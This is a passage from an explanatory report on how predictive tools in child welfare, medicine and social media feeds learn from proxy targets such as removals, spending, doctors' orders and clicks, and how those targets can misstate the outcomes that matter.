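The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats the tool's technical choices as policy decisions. Critics mainly worry that the tool will repeat past discrimination and that people will accept the results as science. The MacArthur Foundation, which funded both groups, summarises further objections: mental health records often reveal a disability, the tool can count one person's history against another, and families cannot amend old data.

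Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that the tool predicts how the system responds rather than the underlying danger. To test this, they linked the tool's scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The table compares children after a high-risk report with children after other reports. It shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and anything higher means the high-risk group had greater odds of a hospital visit.

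| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The injury figures are evidence that the score tracks harm to children as well as officials' habits, though the link is weaker for Black children. Cancer served as a check, because a tool that detects danger at home should not predict it. For all children, the cancer ratio was 1.23, with a margin of error that included 1, meaning no difference, and the developers concluded that the tool picks out only the risk of abuse-related injuries. But among children who were not Black, the cancer ratio was slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury, and its margin of error excluded 1. Something besides danger at home, such as how often families use that hospital, may also explain part of the other ratios.

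### What changed after the county adopted it

In a review of the research, Allegheny County's human services department says that before screeners had the tool, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). "Risk" here is the tool's own score, so these figures show how often screeners' decisions conflicted with that score, not how often they were wrong.

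The review also cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites seemingly contradictory research, in which the tool's own recommendations were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Both findings can be true, because staff using the tool may treat families more equally than either staff without the tool or the tool alone.

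Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The chance of removal within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points, but it also fell by 1.5 points after the more serious reports, for which screeners did not use the tool. Other policies changed over the same years and the pandemic began, so the comparison could not isolate the tool's effect. A fall in removals could mean either that children were safer or that officials had become less willing to remove them.

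*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, of a similar tool, also trained to predict removal within two years. According to the Allegheny review, the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in hospital stays for injuries by 56 percent. Caseworkers do not decide which children are hospitalised for injuries, so these stays are a better measure of safety than removals, though a narrower gap does not necessarily mean fewer injuries overall.

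Staff do not seem to follow the Allegheny tool blindly. During its first year, a software fault caused it to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores better than the displayed ones, presumably because the calls and records gave them other clues. The county also hides the score from investigators, so it can't directly influence the removals that a later version would learn from. It can still influence them indirectly, because a high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened.

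### Compared with copying the screeners

The county could have trained a tool on its screeners' decisions instead. Removal is probably the better target, because by then an investigator has looked into the case and a judge has ruled on it, which will have corrected many of the screener's hasty mistakes. But these reviews won't correct a mistaken belief that screeners, investigators and judges all share. If they all mistook poverty for neglect, the tool would learn the same mistake, and each unjustified removal it predicted would count as a correct prediction.

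| Target | Errors the tool can copy | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Screener's decision | Screeners' shared mistakes | Hospital records |
| Removal from home | Mistakes shared across the system | Hospital records |
| New arrest | Uneven patrols, reporting and arrests | Victim and health surveys |

Independent data can only partly expose these errors. Victim surveys include crimes that nobody reported, but Lum and Isaac note that national surveys are a poor guide to bias in one city's records. The surveys also can't show whether a particular defendant reoffended. Researchers can use hospital records to test individual children's scores, but the records miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

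Allegheny County's tool for allocating housing help uses several targets, so it relies less on any one of them. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes separate models that predict a jail stay, a psychiatric hospital stay and four or more emergency room visits within a year. A jail stay still depends on decisions by police and courts, and the medical targets count only care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

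### The tools in 2025 and 2026

A 2021 ACLU survey found that 11 US states were using predictive tools in child welfare. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties had decision aids similar to Allegheny's. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. Even then, they seldom changed a decision to match the score. They explained disagreements by saying that the tool relied on old records and did not account for context.

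Extreme scores matter more in Allegheny County because they set a default decision on whether to investigate. Under the rules described in the 2024 review, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home. The default is not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. In 2019 the low-risk rule applied only to scores below 11 and children 12 or older. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

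The county still uses the tool, and its current web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 review described it as the probability of problems so serious that a judge would order the child's removal. Unless the county has since changed what the tool predicts, the web page omits that the predicted outcome depends on a judge's decision.

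## Medical tools: doctors' judgments, spending and patients' results

Hospital records provided a check on the Allegheny tool because child protection officials do not write them. But those records also depend on people's decisions, since a diagnosis exists only if a doctor makes it and a bill only if somebody provides care. Builders of medical tools have used doctors' judgments, spending and patients' own reports as targets, and in a few cases researchers have compared two targets on the same patients.

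### Two severity scores for the same knee

Osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint wears down, affects about one in ten American men over 60 and a slightly higher share of women. Radiologists usually grade its severity from an X-ray using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients, and most of that gap remains when researchers compare people with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade might miss some of the damage that causes pain.

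The computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues investigated this by training a neural network to predict patients' knee pain scores from X-rays alone. A tool for grading knees would normally learn to reproduce radiologists' grades instead. The X-rays came from a US study of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and who had answered questions about the pain in each knee. The team trained the network on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of other people.

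In the test group, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. For each score, the table shows how much of this gap disappears when patients are compared with others whose knees that score rates as equally severe. The last two columns give the same figure for the gaps between poorer and richer patients, and between patients with and without a college degree.

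| Severity score | Racial gap left | Racial gap explained | Income gap explained | Education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network trained on pain | 6.1 points | 43% | 32% | 30% |

A tool that agreed with the radiologists 100 percent of the time would still have explained only 9 percent of the racial gap. The X-rays contained the missing information, but the grading scale did not capture it.

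The network might have inferred a patient's race from the image and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. Pierson's team checked this by looking within each racial and income group, where doing so would not help, and the network still predicted pain better than the grade did. Networks trained on diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large sample with no Black patients.

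The network is still a weak predictor of any one person's pain. It accounts for 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grade. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee it uses. More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained, so factors outside the knee may well matter too.

The choice of score could affect who gets a new knee. Pierson's team simulated a rule that makes people candidates for surgery if they have both severe pain and a severe X-ray. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while counting the same number of knees as severe, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 percent. Only a trial could show whether surgery would relieve these patients' pain.

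### Spending as a stand-in for need

Few hospitals have a pain score for every patient, but all insurers have records of what they paid. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that used spending as its target. Hospitals use such tools to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses more appointments and extra help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

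The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 percent.

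The tool was fair when judged by the costs it was built to predict. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

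Both findings hold because the hospital system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, distrust of doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate Black patients' needs. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

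The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The figures are for the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
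| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three would have looked acceptable by the usual measures of accuracy, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments and could have corrected the scores, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of the people who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within those groups.

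The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, without needing to change anything else about the model. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The original target had some merit, because the programme existed partly to save money and the people with the highest future costs could plausibly have gained most from it. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable and note that the whole industry made it. The replacement, a count of chronic conditions, is also flawed, since it includes a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients with diabetes are less likely to be diagnosed, a tool trained on diagnoses will also understate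 their needs, though probably by less.

### What a recorded diagnosis depends on

Two of the same researchers examined this weakness of diagnoses in an earlier paper, *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017). Labels in health data are much less reliable than in most uses of machine learning, where, for example, a photograph labelled "cat" does show a cat. A stroke becomes a code in a hospital's records only if the patient notices symptoms and goes to hospital, and a doctor then suspects a stroke, orders a scan and reads it correctly.

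One example is a model that predicts strokes among emergency patients from their past diagnoses. An earlier stroke was a strong predictor, as expected, but so were accidental injuries, sinus infections and screening for colon cancer, none of which is a plausible cause of stroke. Patients with these entries in their records are those who go to the doctor, so the model had partly learned to identify people who use health care.

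If two groups have the same number of strokes, the one that sees doctors more often will get higher scores, just as heavily patrolled neighbourhoods record more arrests for the same amount of crime. A hospital that used these scores to decide whom to see first would give more attention to people who already get more care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that such models can magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them.

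Obermeyer and Mullainathan later studied how emergency doctors test for heart attacks. In their slides on this work, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, they put the share of wasted tests at up to 90 percent, while missed heart attacks remain a leading cause of malpractice claims. They ask which recorded variable should stand for a blocked artery, such as a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a particular pattern on an electrocardiogram. A model has to predict a specific recorded variable, whereas a physiologist can define a heart attack without choosing one.

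The selective labels problem arises here too, because a patient whom the doctor sends home untested has no test result. The study therefore tracked what happened to patients afterwards. It trained a model to estimate each patient's risk and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match that estimate. If doctors were acting on information missing from the model's data, the high-risk patients they left untested should have done well. But many went on to have heart attacks or other serious heart problems, and some died. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients, who gained nothing from it.

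A doctor might have good reason not to test a patient, such as frailty that makes any heart procedure too dangerous. To account for this, the researchers compared emergency shifts on which doctors tested many patients with shifts on which they tested few, much as the New York bail study compared lenient and strict judges. This comparison helps because patients do not choose their shift by how frail they are. High-risk patients did better when they arrived on a shift with more testing, but low-risk patients did not.

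Financial incentives could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why the same doctors also miss the patients who most need a test. According to the study, doctors make both errors because they rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. A tool trained to predict whom doctors test would repeat these errors, such as passing over a woman whose heart attack feels like nausea.

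### Tools that suggest what other doctors ordered

Some medical tools openly imitate doctors. At Stanford, a group led by the physician Jonathan Chen built OrderRex, which looks up what doctors ordered for similar patients and suggests those tests and drugs. The usual alternative is an order set, a standard list that a hospital committee writes by hand for a condition such as pneumonia.

A later version, described in *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), used a neural network trained on the records of 57,624 patients to predict each doctor's next orders. Doctors went on to order about 32 percent of the items it suggested, compared with 15 percent of those in the hospital's order sets. Both methods covered slightly under half of what doctors ordered, so the network is much less cluttered to use. The higher percentage doesn't mean the advice is better medicine, because a useful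 test that the doctor forgot counts as a wrong suggestion.

Chen's group asked whose orders such a tool should copy. In Stanford Medicine's *How should an algorithm generate recommendations for patient care?*, Chen describes asking colleagues how they would grade a doctor with a single number, which raised the usual complications of sicker patients, readmissions and satisfaction. The group settled on comparing deaths within 30 days with the number a model predicted for those patients, partly because "you can't really game mortality".

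Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had clearly fewer patient deaths than expected and 110 had clearly more. The researchers trained one recommendation tool on patients of the low-mortality clinicians, one on patients of the high-mortality clinicians, and one on patients of any clinician. They measured how well each tool's suggestions matched published guidelines and, separately, what doctors had ordered for patients who did better than expected. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

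| Source of the suggestions | Match with guidelines | Match with orders for patients who did well |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital order sets | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.78 |

Learning from all doctors worked at least as well as learning only from those with the best results. Chen attributes this to averaging, because one doctor's odd habits have little effect among thousands of cases. As with a model of a judge, though, averaging doesn't remove the habits that most doctors share.

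Some of the crowd model's lead may come from its larger training set, which had 5,230 patients compared with 1,046 for the low-mortality model. The second yardstick also only partly measures results. It selects patients who did well, but then checks whether the tool would have ordered what their doctors ordered. If every doctor on the ward prescribed a useless drug, the patients who recovered would have received it too, and a tool that left it out would score lower.

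In a later test, 43 doctors worked through five simulated cases, with the recommender switched on at random for some of them. Doctors used its suggestions in 98 percent of the cases where it was available. They placed slightly more orders with it (a median of 16 instead of 15), and nearly all said it would be useful. A panel of clinicians judged whether the orders were appropriate, but because the patients were simulated, the test could not measure the effect on patients' health.

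### Alerts that follow the doctor

A tool built to predict illness can still copy doctors' judgments if its inputs record what doctors are already doing. *Behind the paper*, an essay about one study of this problem, gives the example of a troponin test, which doctors mostly order when they already suspect a heart attack. A model that uses the order as a warning sign will predict heart attacks well without giving the doctor any new information.

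*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* tested how well models could predict deaths in hospital from records of what staff did. The researchers gave the models only the charges from each patient's first day, which list the care provided but not the patient's condition. When comparing a patient who died in hospital with one who survived, the model ranked the one who died as riskier 89 percent of the time, close to the results of published models that use the full medical record. The models did much worse when the researchers tested them only on heart attack patients, perhaps because these patients all had the same diagnosis, so inferring it from the charges no longer helped to tell them apart.

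The best-known case concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic, whose software holds the records of more than half of US patients, supplies hospitals with a model meant to warn of sepsis early. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In the first test, which used predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 62 percent of the time.

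But some of those predictions came after doctors had recognised the illness. When the researchers removed them, the figure fell to 47 percent, slightly worse than a coin toss. According to Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, it was 53 percent for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the standard test for infection in the blood. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions that a patient has sepsis. The title of the university's announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), raises the same possibility.

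Epic replied that other hospitals had used the same model in different workflows and published good results for patients. Both findings can be true, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion could still bring a nurse or a senior colleague to the bedside sooner. But an alert that only passes on suspicions would not help a hospital that bought the model to catch cases its doctors had missed.

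*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that results for the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals on the same scale. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports higher results for this version, between 0.82 and 0.92.

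It also reports many false alarms, which are hard to avoid when an illness is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alert catches 40 of them but also goes off for a tenth of the other 950, then 95 of its 135 alerts are false.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the new version's inputs, which still include the drugs and procedures a patient has received. The higher figures therefore help doctors only to the extent that they come from predictions made before treatment started.

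The target has a similar problem. The second version learns to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Electronic records have no entry for suspicion, so researchers usually infer it from an order for antibiotics together with a culture. The recorded illness therefore depends partly on whether a doctor acted.

The recorded time of onset can also come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Most evaluations would count an alert 4 hours before onset as early, but it would come 3 hours after the average clinician in this survey had decided to treat.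 Here the clinicians' judgment looks like a better guide to timing than the recorded onset time. All eight patients did have sepsis, though, so the survey can't show how many healthy people the same clinicians would have given antibiotics.

### Language models that physicians grade

In 2023 and 2024, early tests of language models in medicine relied heavily on exam questions with known answers. Researchers have since moved to realistic cases, which have no answer key, and usually ask physicians to grade the model's advice.

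*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (2026) tested HemaGuide, a tool that recommends treatment for blood cancers, on 15 difficult cases in each of three groups of cancers. Four doctors still in specialist training scored each case without knowing which system had produced the advice. HemaGuide gave a median of 11.5 to 12.75 correct recommendations out of 15, depending on the group. The language model it was built on gave 3.5 to 7.5 on its own, and a second model did about the same.

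The blinding and independent scoring make this a careful comparison, and the gap is too wide to be explained by noise in the grading. The residents graded whether the advice matched accepted practice and the guidelines and suited the patient. Guidelines for blood cancers rest largely on trials that measured survival, so agreement with them is some evidence about patients' results. The grades are weaker evidence in difficult cases that guidelines don't settle, where residents rely mostly on training and habit.

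Comparing a tool's suggestions with past orders can build doctors' existing habits into the grade. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (2025) evaluated a language model's suggestions for improving hospital order sets. Three physicians rated the suggestions for accuracy and usefulness, and the researchers also compared them with a year of actual orders. A suggestion to add an item counted as aligned with practice if the item was already among the quarter of items doctors ordered most often, and a suggestion to remove one counted as aligned if doctors rarely used it. This comparison is a sensible check on whether staff will accept a change, but it would be a perverse measure of quality, because the most valuable suggestion may be a test that doctors should order and don't.

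Few studies have followed the patients as well. In one of the largest, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to test a tool called AI Consult. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red marks a likely error that the clinician should look at before going on. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics and compared visits where the clinician had the tool with visits where the clinician didn't. Independent physicians then read the notes from a sample of the visits and looked for mistakes.

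| Measure | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, rated by physicians | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors, rated by physicians | 13% fewer |
| Patients who later said they did not feel better | 3.8%, against 4.3% without the tool |

The first two results were statistically significant. The difference in how patients felt was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the tool changed what clinicians did in ways other physicians approve of, but weak evidence about whether it helped anyone recover.

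The gap between these measures has at least two possible explanations. Care may have improved with little effect on the last row, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Or care may only have looked better, because the physicians graded written notes. A tool that comments on notes will prompt clinicians to write fuller ones, and a fuller note can look like better care when the treatment was the same. The model's advice may also match the physicians' opinions about good practice where following them makes no difference to the patient.

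The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times, so the size of the improvement is out of date. Physicians will probably rate newer models higher, but those ratings won't reduce the uncertainty about patients' results unless someone follows up with the patients.

### Why not simply use patients' results?

Doctors have good reasons to distrust outcome data, one of which is that it is noisy. If AI Consult really lowers the share of patients who don't feel better from 4.3 to 3.8 percent, a trial would need roughly 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, and researchers would have to follow up with all of them. Physicians' ratings can show a difference with a few thousand visits.

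Grading individual doctors by results is harder still. A doctor with 100 patients, each with a 4 percent risk of death, would lose 4 on average, but a doctor of average skill could easily lose 1 or 8 by luck alone. Chen's group allowed for this by selecting only clinicians whose figures were so high or low that they were unlikely to be due to chance. Three quarters of the clinicians fell into neither group.

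Delay is a practical problem because a hospital can't wait ten years to learn whether a knee operation lasted. The tool may also change before the evidence arrives. Epic had been offering a successor to its sepsis model for more than a year by the time Kamran and colleagues published their test of the older model.

More data and a longer wait for results would solve both of these problems, but neither would remove the effect of treatment from the data. In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained a model on deaths from pneumonia, and it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average.

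Suppose 40 percent of patients with some condition die without treatment and 10 percent die with it, and doctors treat 90 out of 100. Nine of the treated patients and four of the others die, so the recorded death rate is 13 percent. A tool trained on these deaths would rate the condition as fairly mild. If a hospital then used the score to decide who could go without treatment, 40 percent of the untreated patients would die. A tool trained to copy the doctors would have correctly recommended treatment.

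The hospital needs to know the risk each patient would face with treatment and without it, but no record contains both. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) study how to estimate such risks when the recorded outcome is also an imperfect proxy for the one that matters. They argue that builders must consider these problems together, because a medical tool can easily face several at once. For example, a model could correct for treatment and still predict spending instead of illness.

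Randomised trials keep treatment from distorting the comparison because chance decides who gets it. Where nobody has run a trial, chance variation in scheduling can sometimes be a partial substitute, as the differences between emergency shifts were in the heart attack study.

Pierson's target avoided more of these problems than most because patients could report their pain on the day of the X-ray, whether or not a doctor had believed them or ordered anything. But among the patients who did not qualify for surgery, those whose knees the network scored as worst were the most likely to be taking painkillers, which would have reduced the pain they reported.

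## Recommendation systems: what people click and what they value

Pierson's network learned from what patients reported about their own knees. A recommendation system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products someone sees next. It also learns from the people it serves, but mostly from what they do. Its usual target is engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Engagement stands in for the construct, how much people value what they see, which no platform can record directly.

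### How clicks become a ranking

For each post it might show, the system predicts how likely the user is to take various actions. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × expected seconds of viewing + …

X (formerly Twitter) says its "For You" feed puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Slashdot reported that X published the feed's code, including the weights, in August 2026. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code, a like counts for 0.5 and each second of viewing for 0.004, so 125 seconds of viewing count as much as one like.

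Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and would look at it for 5 seconds. She has a 2 percent chance of liking a video of a street fight but would watch it for 30 seconds. On these two signals alone, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 and the video scores 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13. The video ranks first, although she is five times as likely to like the photo.

The designer chooses the weights, like the points on a detention form, and can make some count against a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large negative weight to the chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested".

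### Copying the person the tool serves

A bail tool that copies a judge's mistakes harms defendants, while a feed that copies a user's mistakes harms the user herself. Court records can show that a judge was wrong about who would return to court, but nobody knows better than the user what she values, so a platform can check her clicks only against other things she does or says.

Engagement can hide a gap between a user's quick choices and what she would choose if she thought about it. More data will average out her accidental clicks, just as a model of a judge removes the noise in the judge's decisions, but it won't close this gap. If she always stops to watch fights and always regrets it, the system will learn to show her fights.

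### A model of users with inconsistent preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she would rather he put it somewhere else.

In their mathematical model, a user views posts one at a time. If a post appeals to her impulses, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise she stops to consider whether she wants to continue. Four quantities determine what happens:

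- v is the average value she gets from a post while she still wants to be there.
- W is the value of what she could have done with the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each post, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post triggers the impulse to continue, which the paper calls moreishness.

On average she wants 1/(1 − q) posts. After that she gains nothing, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs her W. This gives:

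posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five posts. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she would have viewed 14 posts and ended up 4 worse off. The model assumes she can foresee this, so she stays away. A platform that measured only engagement would see it double and then drop suddenly to zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

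Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and better posts raise q to 0.875, she views eight posts and her benefit is 8. The platform records the same session length in the third row of the table, where her benefit is only 2.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, someone may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered her question. But if no post strongly tempts users to keep scrolling and all posts are about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit.

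In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm in the table comes from misreading their behaviour and not from greed. Another assumption is that users' reflective preferences are their real ones, but some people may be right to enjoy an evening of silly videos that they would never have planned.

### Rushed choices and biased rankings

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether algorithms learn more prejudice from quick choices than from careful ones. In an online experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and others had 15 minutes and a slower clock.

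The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those who were not rushed. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices. The one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations, while the one trained on unrushed choices ranked them about one place higher.

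A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. The algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased, with a bias of 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unrushed choices. But the men's own preference was 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when not, neither clearly different from zero. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which can expose and enlarge a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That could explain why both algorithms were biased, but not why the one trained on rushed choices was more biased.

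The researchers also compared two Facebook features. News Feed ranks posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking harder about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to, so the theory predicts more bias in News Feed. The researchers recorded the first 60 items that each feature showed users and asked them to rate the items. They defined groups by race in the United States and by religion, Hindu or Muslim, in India.

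| Feature | Own-group advantage, US | Own-group advantage, India |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed | 1.19 places | 1.11 places |
| People You May Know | None detected | None detected |

These figures compare items that users rated equally. On average, users said they wanted to see posts from both groups about equally, so News Feed's tilt did not reflect those preferences.

The same pattern in two very different countries is suggestive, but the two features are not directly comparable. Users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them and suggested friends by how familiar they were. The features also differ in many ways besides how quickly people use them, and the researchers could not inspect either algorithm.

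### People click what they are shown

A feed also influences the clicks it is trained on. People usually start at the top and stop before the end, so a post near the top gets more clicks even if it is no better than the rest, an effect called position bias.

News Feed can add to a user's own bias. For 104 of the American users, Agan and colleagues also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7 percent of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9 percent of those they had interacted with. The researchers call this a "double penalty" because posts by people of other races are less likely to be seen and, once seen, less likely to get a reaction.

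Position bias has the same structure as the problem with arrest records:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(click given seen)

*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) estimates the chance that a user sees an item as (1/rank)^η, where η measures how severe the bias is. If η is 1 and 1,000 people open a feed, about 200 of them see the item in fifth place.

| | Post in first place | Post in fifth place |
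|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Clicks per person who sees it | 10% | 20% |
| Corrected clicks | 100 | 200 |

A system that learned from raw clicks would keep the wrong post at the top. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this by dividing each click by the chance that the user saw the item, so a click in fifth place counts five times in this example. The weights can be much smaller in practice. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used clicks from a real search engine, with weights that rose from 1 for the top result to only 2.51 for the tenth.

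A platform can find the right weights by shuffling the order of posts for a small random sample of users. Every post is then equally likely to appear in every position, so any difference in clicks between first and fifth position must come from the position itself. But these users get a worse feed.

Reweighting can't help a post that the system never shows, because there are no clicks to reweight. This is the selective labels problem again, but the platform can solve it by showing some posts at random, which is much easier to justify than releasing defendants at random. Neither method corrects for impulse, because both estimate how many people would click on a post if they saw it, including people who might regret the click.

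### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that it merely reflects users' own preferences. Someone who follows angry accounts may want an angry feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes this as a common criticism of studies that use automated accounts instead of real people.

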